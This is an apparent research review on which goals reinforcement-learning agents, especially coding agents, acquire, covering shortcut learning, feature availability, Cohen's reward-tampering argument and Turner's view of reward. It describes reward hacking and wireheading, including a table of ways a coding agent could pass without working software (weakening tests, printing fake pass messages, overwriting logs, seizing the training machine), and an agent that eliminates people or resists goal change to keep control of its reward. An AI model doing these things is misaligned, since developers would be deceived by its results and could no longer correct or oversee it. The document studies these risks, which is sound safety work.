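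Before training, colour was the easiest of the three features to decode, then shape, then texture. After training on images in which two of these features always went together, so that either gave the right label, networks represented colour much more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes training made the less strongly represented feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, although it still predicted the label perfectly.

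Another experiment tested whether a network would use a reliable feature or an easy one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy feature that a single weighted sum could compute, and the second half contained a hard one that required an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time in every version of the experiment, while the easy one ranged from 50% (useless) to 100%. When the easy feature was weak, the network used the hard one. But when the easy feature was 80% reliable, the network already preferred it, though the hard one was still more reliable.

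Separately trained networks also represented their inputs more similarly when they had learned an easy feature than when they had learned a hard one. The similarity score between two runs averaged 0.62 for networks trained on shape, the easier feature, and 0.41 for networks trained on texture. Random variation between runs may therefore matter more when the learned solution is hard to compute.

### Predictivity and availability

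The experiments so far show that networks can prefer an easy feature to a reliable one, but they don't vary ease by degrees. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. They also describe availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its statistics justify. Inferring availability from the network's choices would make that definition circular, so they set the factors they expected to affect availability in advance and then observed which feature the network used.

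Their data start from a label $y$ that is either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers. One, $z_s$, is the potential shortcut, and the other, $z_c$, is the core feature that a good classifier should mostly use. Each hidden number varies around $y\mu_i$ with a variance of 1, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

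A larger $\mu_i$ moves the two classes further apart and raises $\rho_i$. For example, $\mu_i = 1.28$ gives a predictivity of 90%. The network never receives the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list $x$ of 100 numbers that mixes them:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in input space, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are amplifications. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it more predictive of the label. In some experiments the researchers also nested a feature, passing it through random layers of computation before mixing it in, so the network had to undo those layers to recover it.

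They could not count every use of the shortcut as a mistake, because even an ideal classifier gives some weight to a feature that carries information. They therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

To measure reliance, they gave the classifier $n = 900$ test points spread evenly over all combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and recorded its answers $\hat{y}_i$:

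$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

With answers coded as 0 and 1, a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks preferred the more available one. They still preferred the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core feature, as long as it was amplified enough. With the shortcut at 85% and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks showed a larger bias toward the shortcut than shallower ones. Linear networks were close to the ideal classifier, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased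 the bias.

The researchers then drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. The network relied more on the circle when it was larger, even when its colour predicted the label less well than the square's. They also used Waterbirds, a set of images of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, but the more reliably the background also indicated it in training, the worse the network did on birds against the wrong background. Its accuracy fell much further than an ideal classifier's. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird.

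In photographs, how large an object appears is one source of availability. There is no equivalent list of sources for text or for records of an agent's actions.

### An explanation from very wide networks

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input would change the network's answer to another. In an extremely wide network this function barely changes during training, so the kernel and the data are enough to predict what the network will learn. The kernel can be broken into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The network's error on a pattern shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the error on the second is still at 63% of its starting value when the error on the first has fallen to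 1%.

Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive a two-layer network's learned answers are to the amplification of each feature. Without nonlinear units, availability makes no difference. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is its amplification. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. By the same formula, it is more sensitive to a feature with a predictivity of 80% ($\mu = 0.84$) than to one with 90% ($\mu = 1.28$) once the first feature's amplification is more than about 1.5 times the second's.

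That threshold is only a rough guide, because the calculation uses a simplified formula for the kernel and assumes that the network is extremely wide and that the examples of each class lie close together. The sensitivities to the two features also agree in their first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth, so the result gives the direction of the preference but little idea of its strength.

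Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend this account to shortcuts that arise because most training examples share an attribute, like the cows that are nearly always on grass. They treat the data as a set of clusters, some large and some small, and study networks without nonlinear units. Patterns that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also carry more weight once training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the weight of cluster $k$ is

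$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in the cluster, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ the distance of its centre from zero and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters hold 45% of the examples each, two others hold 5% each, and all the centres are at distance 1. With a variance of 1, each large cluster has a weight of 0.31 and each small one 0.05. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the frequent pattern hardly dominates at all.

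This need not contradict the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks without nonlinear units are unbiased. They varied how strongly a feature appears in each input, while Lim and colleagues varied how many examples share it. Hermann and colleagues also assumed tight clusters, for which cluster size makes little difference in Lim's formula. Lim and colleagues argue that real data are more spread out.

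They also tested the account on a pretrained ResNet-18, using Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs. For each dataset they inspected the network's answers, worked out by hand which label it seemed to have learned in place of the true one, and measured how closely each label matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The learned label matched them more closely than the true label did. They had chosen the learned label because it agreed with the network's answers, so that agreement is not evidence for the account, but the procedure did not guarantee the closer match to the patterns. They acknowledge that their measure can miss some shortcuts, and that a cluster further from zero is learned faster but can end up with less weight, so learning speed is an imperfect guide to what a finished network uses.

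### Where the preference comes from

Researchers disagree about the source of simplicity bias, and *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises several positions. Some researchers argue that simple functions occupy most of the space of possible weights, so training is likely to find one. Others have found that activation functions make networks with random weights compute simple functions even before training. Marty and colleagues derive a similar preference from how briefly one can describe a rule and the errors it leaves.

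*Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may be biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns in our datasets happen to be simple. Either bias could explain why networks learn the average difference between classes before more intricate statistics, and why language models first learn which words are common and which word tends to follow which. In most experiments the two explanations predict the same result. They predict different results for a complex pattern that appears in every training example, and the goal of producing working software could be one.

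### Pretrained models

Most of these experiments are small and artificial. The researchers chose the features, usually two, and trained fairly small networks from scratch on a single label. To predict what a coding agent will learn, we need to know which features it can easily use after pretraining. The state of an untrained network tells us little about this, because the agent starts as a language model that has already learned many features from text.

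*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes an experiment in which Lovering and colleagues could predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model's decisions from how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. According to *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), they also found that the amount of fine-tuning data a model needs before it relies on the relevant feature depends on how much easier the misleading feature is to extract. The 2023 paper found that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is also biased towards features that are easier to extract.

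A model can represent a feature without using it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a BERT-style language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface pattern. It found that the models learned to represent grammatical features first and developed a preference for using them later. More pretraining can therefore turn a feature that a model represents but does not use into one that it uses by default.

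Recent work on language models is consistent with this view, though it seldom tests a shortcut against an intended rule. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified attention mechanism and show that ordinary training learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. They then fine-tuned four pretrained models on mathematics problems, repeating or varying the examples that a smaller model had been slow to learn, and accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They interpret this as a reduction in simplicity bias, but practice on harder examples could also explain some of the gain. The models have between 0.6 and 2.7 billion weights, far fewer than current coding agents, but scale may not remove the bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation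 Models* (2025) reviews evidence that larger networks have, if anything, a stronger preference for simple solutions.

The content of the training data can reverse the preference. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on a task with an abstract rule and a shortcut, which was that particular words usually played particular roles. The researchers then tested the models with the words' roles reversed. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test when the words had always kept their roles in training. With a larger vocabulary, the models learned the rule however consistently the words had kept their roles. One explanation is that a larger vocabulary means more roles to memorise, while the rule stays the same.

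Models don't always prefer the same rule, either. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. All had learned their training data perfectly. When the first auxiliary verb in a sentence was not the one in the main clause, some models moved the first one, while others correctly moved the one in the main clause. When two rules are about equally available, chance may still decide which one a model learns.

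### Working software or a passing suite

The theory predicts which feature a network will favour once we know how available each feature is to that network. Hermann and colleagues identified the sources of availability only in images, so we cannot use the theory to predict which feature the coding agent will favour. Three factors from the research on classifiers seem likely to apply to the coding agent too.

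| Factor | Makes "the software works" more available | Makes "the suite passes" more available |
|---|---|---|
| Direct visibility in the input | The agent can run the program and see what it does; test results stay hidden until it submits | Test results appear on screen after every change, always in the same form |
| Concepts learned in pretraining | The model has learned from text what programs are for and how they go wrong | The model has learned from text how test suites work and what makes them pass |
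| Frequency across tasks | Training covers many kinds of work, and in most of them someone needs a working result | Training consists mostly of tasks with a test suite |

The reward signal and the intended outcome probably differ most in how visible they are. Suppose the agent can run the tests that determine its reward, and after each change it sees a line with the number of tests that passed. A network can decide when it has finished by recognising a few words in that line, which has a fixed format. Whether the program works is not written anywhere, so the network would have to infer it from the task description, the code and the program's output. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the test result is amplified and the state of the software is nested, so a policy that pursues the signal has the advantage.

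If the tests run only after the agent has submitted, the order may reverse. The agent must predict from the code whether the suite will pass, and for that it mainly needs to know whether the program works. To aim at passing the suite, it must also estimate what mistakes the tests might contain. In this set-up, "the suite passes" is the nested feature, and an outcome-directed policy is the simpler one. The theory can therefore predict different goals for identical agents trained in different environments.

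The effect of pretraining is harder to judge. A model that has read a great deal of code and discussion of code will have concepts for both working programs and passing tests. It may link the two closely, because programmers often treat passing tests as evidence that a program works. RoBERTa's example suggests that having both concepts won't settle which one guides behaviour. A more capable model may find it easier to tell whether a program works, which would favour pursuing the intended outcome. But it may also be better at predicting whether its code will pass the tests, and it isn't clear which ability improves faster.

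The effect of frequency depends on how one describes the goals. In training only on programming tasks, a test suite appears in almost every task and has the same form each time, much like the large clusters that Lim and colleagues study. If training also includes essays and customer complaints, passing a test suite is relevant to only some of the tasks. "Solve the person's problem" and "satisfy whatever process assigns the score" then both recur more often than "make the suite pass". Broader training would therefore weaken the narrow goal of passing tests without necessarily favouring the intended outcome.

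Availability could matter more than small differences in reward. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 10 faulty suites, the suite's verdict always matches the reward, and the state of the software matches it 99% of the time. Shah's networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored features that were always right. If agents resemble those classifiers, the verdict's one-point advantage would not prevent training from producing an outcome-directed agent, provided that working software was the more available feature. If the verdict was more available, both availability and reward would favour an agent that pursues the signal.

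A developer could use a version of Hermann and Lampinen's method to find out which goal the theory predicts for an agent. They would collect working and broken programs, with passing and failing test suites for each, and present them to the pretrained model before reinforcement learning begins. They would then train one linear decoder to read from the model's internal activity whether a program works, and another to read whether its test suite passes. The collection needs programs for which the two answers differ, because otherwise both decoders could use the same information. The theory would predict that the agent's goal will be whichever feature is easier to decode.

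A feature that a decoder can read easily may still play little part in what an agent does, because an agent uses features over a long series of actions, while a classifier uses them to choose a label. The comparison also covers only the two goals that the developer thought to test. An error message on the screen may be more available than either the state of the software or the result of the full test suite, and an agent could learn to make error messages disappear.

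## The view that the reward signal becomes the goal

A developer who suspects that an image classifier identifies cows by the background can retrain it on pictures of cows on beaches. This works because the background can be varied independently of the label. Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody can separate an agent's reward from the signal that delivers it, because every reward reaches the agent through some physical channel. The hypothesis that the channel is what matters therefore always fits the agent's experience. If they are right, a capable enough agent will come to pursue its reward signal even when its designers have measured exactly what they want.

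### The box and the camera

The argument begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the argument does not depend on a badly chosen measure. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and must learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

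In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen describes two hypotheses that would explain every past reward equally well. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, so it tracks the state of the world. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees. Both fit because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

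*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a notation that shows why the two are not on an equal footing. A principal, the person or process that judges the agent, observes the state of the world $s$ and gives it an inner reward $\check{r} = u(s)$. The agent receives only the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

where $d_s$ stands for whatever the state of the world does to the reward on its way to the agent. In the example, $u(s)$ is the number on the box. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of $u(s)$ and the proximal hypothesis predicts $d_s(u(s))$. These are equal as long as the number arrives unchanged. If something changes it, the agent receives $d_s(u(s))$ by definition, so the distal prediction fails and the proximal one holds.

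An agent that considers both hypotheses plausible has a reason to test them. Two of the researchers describe such a test in an article that The Decoder republished. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and its reward matches the number on the paper.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the rule by which an idealised agent would learn from this. The agent starts with a weight $w(\nu)$ for each world-model $\nu$, a hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations $o$ and rewards $r$. After a history $h$ of actions $a$ and their results, the weights are

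$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k<t} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k)$$

The product of the probabilities a model assigned to each observation is the probability it assigned to everything that has happened. If two models have always made the same predictions, training doesn't change the ratio of the agent's confidence in them. If the agent starts out 1,000 times more confident in the distal hypothesis, and then sees a result to which the proximal hypothesis assigned a probability of 99% and the distal one 1%, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. A second such result puts the proximal hypothesis ahead by about 10 to 1.

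From then on, the agent chooses actions that keep the camera's number high. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent whose camera looks for a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it. More energy would always make the camera a little safer, even from comets, so Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for growing food.

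The argument also applies to agents that learn their goal from something other than a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches people act, infers what they were trying to achieve and pursues that. Cohen points out that the recorded actions reliably had the effect, among others, of putting human-like actions into the agent's machine, so the agent could infer that this was what the people were trying to achieve.

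### Six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind the conclusion and discusses how most of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A policy that does a narrow task well without working out its aim as it goes |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when information is worth getting | An agent that avoids anything untried |
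| It has no overwhelming prior preference for the distal hypothesis | A chess program |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about rewards before the operator leaves |
| It can beat less capable opponents where winning is possible | An agent not much more capable than people |

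The last two assumptions determine how dangerous the agent would be. A coding agent could pursue its reward signal without either of them, so which goal the agent acquires depends on the other four.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends mainly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.7 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and the agent gives up one step's reward to run a test. An agent with five steps left, including the test, should run it only if it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above about 58%. An agent with a million steps left should run it if the probability is above about 1 in 430,000. This calculation leaves out what the agent would give up to gain control and the risk that people notice and shut it down. Cohen thinks that risk would deter an agent not yet powerful enough to prevent this.

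Cohen has designed an agent that violates the assumption of rational planning, although that assumption looks like the safest. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers its most probable world-models, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. For almost any untried action, one of these models predicts a bad result, so the agent avoids the action or asks a human mentor to choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that, given an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never itself cause a type of event that has not happened before, such as putting paper in front of the camera. The idealised agent needs far too much computation to build, although Cohen mentions a practical design by other researchers that works similarly.

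### Why wider training may not remove the goal

The interviewers asked Cohen whether developers could train the proximal hypothesis away, perhaps by holding paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent to disregard those numbers. Cohen replied that the instruction has to reach the agent somehow, for example through a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits all the data again and is only a little more complicated. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might lead an agent to ignore the hypothesis altogether, and he would like researchers to find out whether this happens.

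The coding agent's developers would have the same difficulty. Suppose they find that the agent satisfies the visible tests with code that doesn't work, so they base the reward on a second, hidden suite. Training then weakens the aim of passing the visible tests, but not the aim of satisfying whatever determines the reward. If the developers then let human reviewers overrule both suites, the agent can aim to please the reviewers. Developers training a system to recognize cows know the right label whatever the background shows, so they can penalize reliance on the background. With the coding agent, any correction becomes part of the reward, so no training example can penalize aiming at the reward as finally assigned.

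Højmark and colleagues make a related claim about language models, which does not require the model to run experiments on its reward. The standard remedy for a proxy goal is to add training situations in which the proxy and the true objective diverge. They argue that this may fail if the model correctly predicts what its grader rewards, because it will then behave as intended in the new situations too, and training will have nothing to penalise. If the model predicts wrongly, training corrects it, but the correction may only teach it what this grader rewards in this setting and leave its preference for pleasing graders intact. As preliminary support, they cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

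The claim depends on a reward-seeking model predicting the grader about as well as an outcome-directed model predicts what the user wants. This may not hold on unfamiliar tasks. When a user asks for a working calendar program, what they want is fairly clear, but the model can only guess which properties the grader checks. If guessing at the grader leads to worse programs, the reward-seeking model gets less reward, and training on a wider range of tasks would weaken its tendency to pursue reward. Developers could encourage this by making graders hard to predict but still accurate.

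The claim also concerns only how a goal persists once a model has it. When the grader rewards only the intended behaviour, a policy that pursues the reward signal receives exactly the same reward as one that pursues the intended outcome, so the claim gives no reason to expect training to find the policy that pursues the signal.

### A strong prior for the intended outcome

An agent won't give up reward to test a hypothesis it considers absurd. Cohen's example is a chess program. The distal hypothesis, "I get reward when I win", is short and explains all of the program's experience. The proximal alternative involves a planet, a computer that simulates a chess game, and a physical record of the result that someone could change. Cohen expects a rational agent in this position to take the distal hypothesis for granted, and points out that it could hardly test the alternative by moving pawns.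 The chess program would therefore pursue the intended outcome.

A common way to favour simpler hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's prior weight for each additional bit needed to describe it. If the proximal hypothesis is 10 bits longer, the agent favours the distal one by 1,024 to 1. In the calculation above, a test would then be worthwhile for an agent with more than about 2,400 steps left. With 30 additional bits, the ratio is about a billion to 1, and the agent would need about 2.5 billion steps. Small differences in how easily an agent can express the two hypotheses therefore greatly affect whether it would ever test them.

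Cohen replies that the difference shrinks as agents become more general. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, as a pretrained coding agent does, can express the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity. Its distal hypothesis might even be the longer one, since "the script returns 1" is easier to specify than "the program does what the customer needs", although pretraining may also have made the intended outcome the easier concept for the agent to use. Cohen says the assumption about the prior can hold or fail for the same agent, depending on how its developers deliver the reward.

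### Policies that never receive their reward

The agent with the camera receives rewards as it acts, treats them as evidence, and chooses its actions to increase them. A network trained with policy gradients need not do any of this. The weight update uses the reward, but the network does not need it as an input, and a coding agent may finish its work before the test suite produces a score. The network never has to form a hypothesis about its reward, which is partly why Turner expects a goal other than reward. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward internally.

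*AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors, so that every later reward becomes the largest number the program can handle, about $10^{16}$. The accompanying text calls this "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. That is true of an agent built to maximise reward, but it is not evidence that training a network produces such an agent.

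Cohen answered this objection in the interview. He asked the hosts to imagine an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. An agent can interfere with anything it observes. He also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. For narrow systems, he thinks the dispute is partly about wording. When others say that a chess program simply wants to win, he would say that it is convinced that reward comes from winning.

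Cohen's video game example fits coding agents quite well, because they read error messages and test results as they work. But it leads to a somewhat different conclusion, that the agent would learn to pursue the feedback it sees, which need not be the number that changes its weights. Cohen describes a chatbot that takes "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success and might tamper with its microphone to hear it more often. This chatbot would have no reason to pursue a hidden grader's rating. His point about trying is weaker, because an agent that works hard to produce good software is also trying, and it gets just as much reward when the intended outcome and the reward coincide.

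Human evolution looks like a counterexample, as the interviewers suggested, because natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people make this their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can select only among lives that people actually lead, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations where its old proxy goals fail. He expects better algorithms to discard such policies much faster than evolution does. This is a good reason to doubt that crude proxies will survive, but not a reason to expect a system to pursue the reward signal rather than an intended outcome that the reward tracks accurately.

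Cohen also expects an agent that commits to one of several hypotheses that fit its past equally well to be less capable than one that keeps an open mind. The open-minded agent would try the most likely goal in a new environment, see what reward it gets, and adjust. As he notes, this requires the agent to keep seeing its reward. A coding agent that is no longer being trained and gets no score from its users cannot adjust this way, so it may keep whichever goal it learned.

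### Which link in the chain is the goal

"The reward signal" can refer to several things. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some texts on reinforcement learning equate the reward signal with the reward function, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which defines what the designers want. The signal also passes through several physical stages, so in Cohen's example the term could mean the number in the camera's image, the number that the reading program sends down a wire, or the value in a memory cell. A coding agent's reward passes through a similar chain.

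| What the agent aims at | How it could get this without working software |
|---|---|
| Tests that pass | Weaken the tests or recite the expected answers |
| A message on the screen that the tests passed | Print the message |
| A return value of 1 from the test script | Change the script so that it never runs the tests |
| A reward of 1 in the training log | Overwrite the entry |
| A reward of 1 in the weight update | Take control of the machine that runs the training |

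Passing the tests and having the log record a 1 normally go together, so the policy of pursuing the reward signal is itself underspecified. If a fault in the logging software recorded a 1 for a program that had failed its tests, an agent that aimed to pass the tests would keep working, while an agent that aimed for a 1 in the log would stop.

The interviewers asked why an agent would secure its camera when it could simply change its own code. Cohen answered that an agent convinced that reward is the number the camera records has no reason to change its code. An agent that aimed at a memory cell could set the cell to its maximum, but people might reset the cell the next day, so the agent would still want to stop them. His conclusion about very powerful agents therefore hardly depends on whether the agent aims at the camera's number or the memory cell. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)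 had already made the underlying point that an objective function always runs on some physical system, so some sequences of actions would replace it.

For less powerful agents, the link affects both their behavior and how developers can respond. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes between exploiting a measure that captures the objective poorly and interfering with the measurement itself, which it calls wireheading. Better tests help against an agent that recites expected answers, but not against one that overwrites the log, which must be kept in a system where it cannot access its reward signal. Similarly, Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that choosing the reward carefully enough would solve the problem. Restricting access stops the tampering but does not change the agent's aim.

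Wider training can remove an aim at any of the earlier links. A message on the screen is highly available, but training can expose an agent that aims at it. Developers could also deliberately corrupt the log in some episodes and use the correct reward in the weight update, so that an agent that aimed at the log would lose reward. They cannot do the same with the number used in the weight update, because that number is the reward. But it is the hardest for the agent to see, since the training algorithm may compute it on another machine after the agent has finished. An agent could aim at it only through a general idea of "whatever scores my work", which a language model could have learned from reading about how developers train such models.

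## The view that an outcome or a correlated proxy becomes the goal

Cohen's agent can test what its reward depends on because it observes the reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is about networks that need not observe any reward. It treats reward as something that changes a network, so what the network comes to pursue depends on what it was doing when the changes happened. On this view, a coding agent that spends its training writing and repairing programs should come to pursue working software or something that usually accompanies it, such as a screen without error messages.

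### How reward shapes a policy

Turner's main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward, a process known as credit assignment. These might include the thought that the evening will be fun, the knowledge that the shop is nearby and the habit of lifting a slice when hungry, and all of them become more likely in similar situations. Credit assignment strengthens a thought about reward only if the person had that thought. Someone who ordered the pizza to activate their reward circuitry would become slightly more likely to act for that reason again, and Turner thinks this is the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimiser.

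He then describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. He calls the button's product a "cognition-updater", after its effect on the network, because the word "reward" suggests pleasure. Pressing the button itself would make the robot more inclined to press it again. But even if the robot learned how the button works, it would have no reason to seek that change, because training has only strengthened its tendency to notice and collect rubbish.

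Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he reworded this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, because the original claim isn't true in general. The policy-gradient formula contains only an action and the state in which the agent took it. The update mostly changes the weights that most affect that action's probability, and those weights may have played little part in choosing it. Turner still thinks training extends concepts the network already uses more easily than it builds new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves can learn from one fright with a bear to run from large furry animals. This is close to the view that networks learn what they can most easily compute, and Turner, too, cites the neural tangent kernel.

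Turner argues that when developers keep the policies that earn the most reward, they select for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as for aiming at reward itself. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge. It also gives an extreme case in which a network could earn high reward without any thought of reward, by memorising a good action for every training situation.

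Turner also considers why an agent wouldn't think early on, "If I put the rubbish away, I'll get reward." He asks why, in a blue room, it wouldn't just as readily think, "If I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue." This comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers can make the thought about blue walls useless by training the agent in rooms of other colours. They can't make the thought about reward useless in a similar way, for the reason Cohen gives about his proximal hypothesis.

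### What an agent never tries

Some algorithms come with a proof that they will find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimates $V$ of how much reward can follow from each state, and updates it repeatedly:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can earn 1 per step by staying where it is, staying is worth 10 in total. Once the updates have carried value back from state to state, a reward of 1,000 that lies 20 steps away is worth about 122 in the agent's current state, so the agent sets off toward it. Turner's example is very rewarding drugs on the other side of the world. If the proof applied to people, he writes, their own learning algorithm could force them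 to become addicts.

The proof requires the algorithm to consider every action in every state. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so its designers have to limit what it explores. Turner concludes that such proofs give no information about whether a real agent will come to pursue its reward signal. An agent that never presses the button during training never gets an update that makes pressing it more likely, however large the reward would have been.

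An agent might still press the button by accident early in training. Turner advises keeping the button away until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. By then, he expects the agent to have acquired a goal that the button threatens. A robot that aims to put rubbish away can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into one that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish, so it decides not to press it. The same reasoning would lead an agent to protect a crude proxy goal as firmly as the intended one. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, notes that an agent might take control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its goal.

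### A reward that always follows the button

A commenter on the essay asked about a slightly wrong reward, where reaching the goal earns reward 99.5% of the time but pressing a button always does. Turner replied that his argument would hold even if the goal were rewarded only half the time, although training might be slower. When something other than the goal earned reward, the agent would probably acquire other tendencies that are active in particular contexts. He said the button's consistent reward would matter only if the agent explored pressing it early in training, in which case the agent would come to value pressing it or something correlated with pressing it.

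A simplified calculation shows what this reply depends on. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between the task and the button, and $p$ is its probability of choosing the button. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average rewards of the two choices. The average policy-gradient update then raises the log-odds of pressing the button in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With a step size of 1 and small $p$, the button therefore takes about $1/(p\Delta)$ updates to become as likely as the task.

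| Starting probability of pressing the button | Goal rewarded 99.5% of the time ($\Delta = 0.005$) | Goal rewarded half the time ($\Delta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 200,000 updates | about 2,000 updates |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 200 million updates | about 2 million updates |

Exploration matters as much as Turner claims, because an agent that is a thousand times less likely to try the button takes a thousand times longer to switch to pressing it. But the accuracy of the reward matters too. Cutting it from 99.5% to 50% makes the switch a hundred times faster, so Turner's argument holds for very inaccurate rewards only if the agent almost never tries the button. These figures are averages, and real training is noisier.

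The commenter then proposed an experiment. An agent does a simple task in one part of a grid, and afterwards an automated system sets a pattern of buttons in another part, which determines the reward. The system sets the pattern to match the agent's success at the task 99% of the time and at random otherwise. The commenter expected an ordinary policy-gradient agent to learn the task and never touch the buttons, as long as pressing them at random usually brought a very bad reward. If random pressing did little harm, the commenter expected a sizeable fraction of such agents to learn to press them. The commenter expected the same of model-based agents, which learn to predict the results of their actions and plan with those predictions, even if wrong settings brought a very bad reward. An agent built to explore, such as Agent 57, was expected to be much better at finding the buttons and collecting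 the extra 1%.

Turner called these predictions similar to his own. He repeated that an agent that hadn't found the buttons early wouldn't want to press them once it could understand them. The commenter thought Agent 57 would press them as soon as it worked out how, because the design changes that help agents find rare rewards in hard games also make them act as if reward motivated them. Turner hadn't studied Agent 57 but expected otherwise, and nobody in the exchange ran the experiment.

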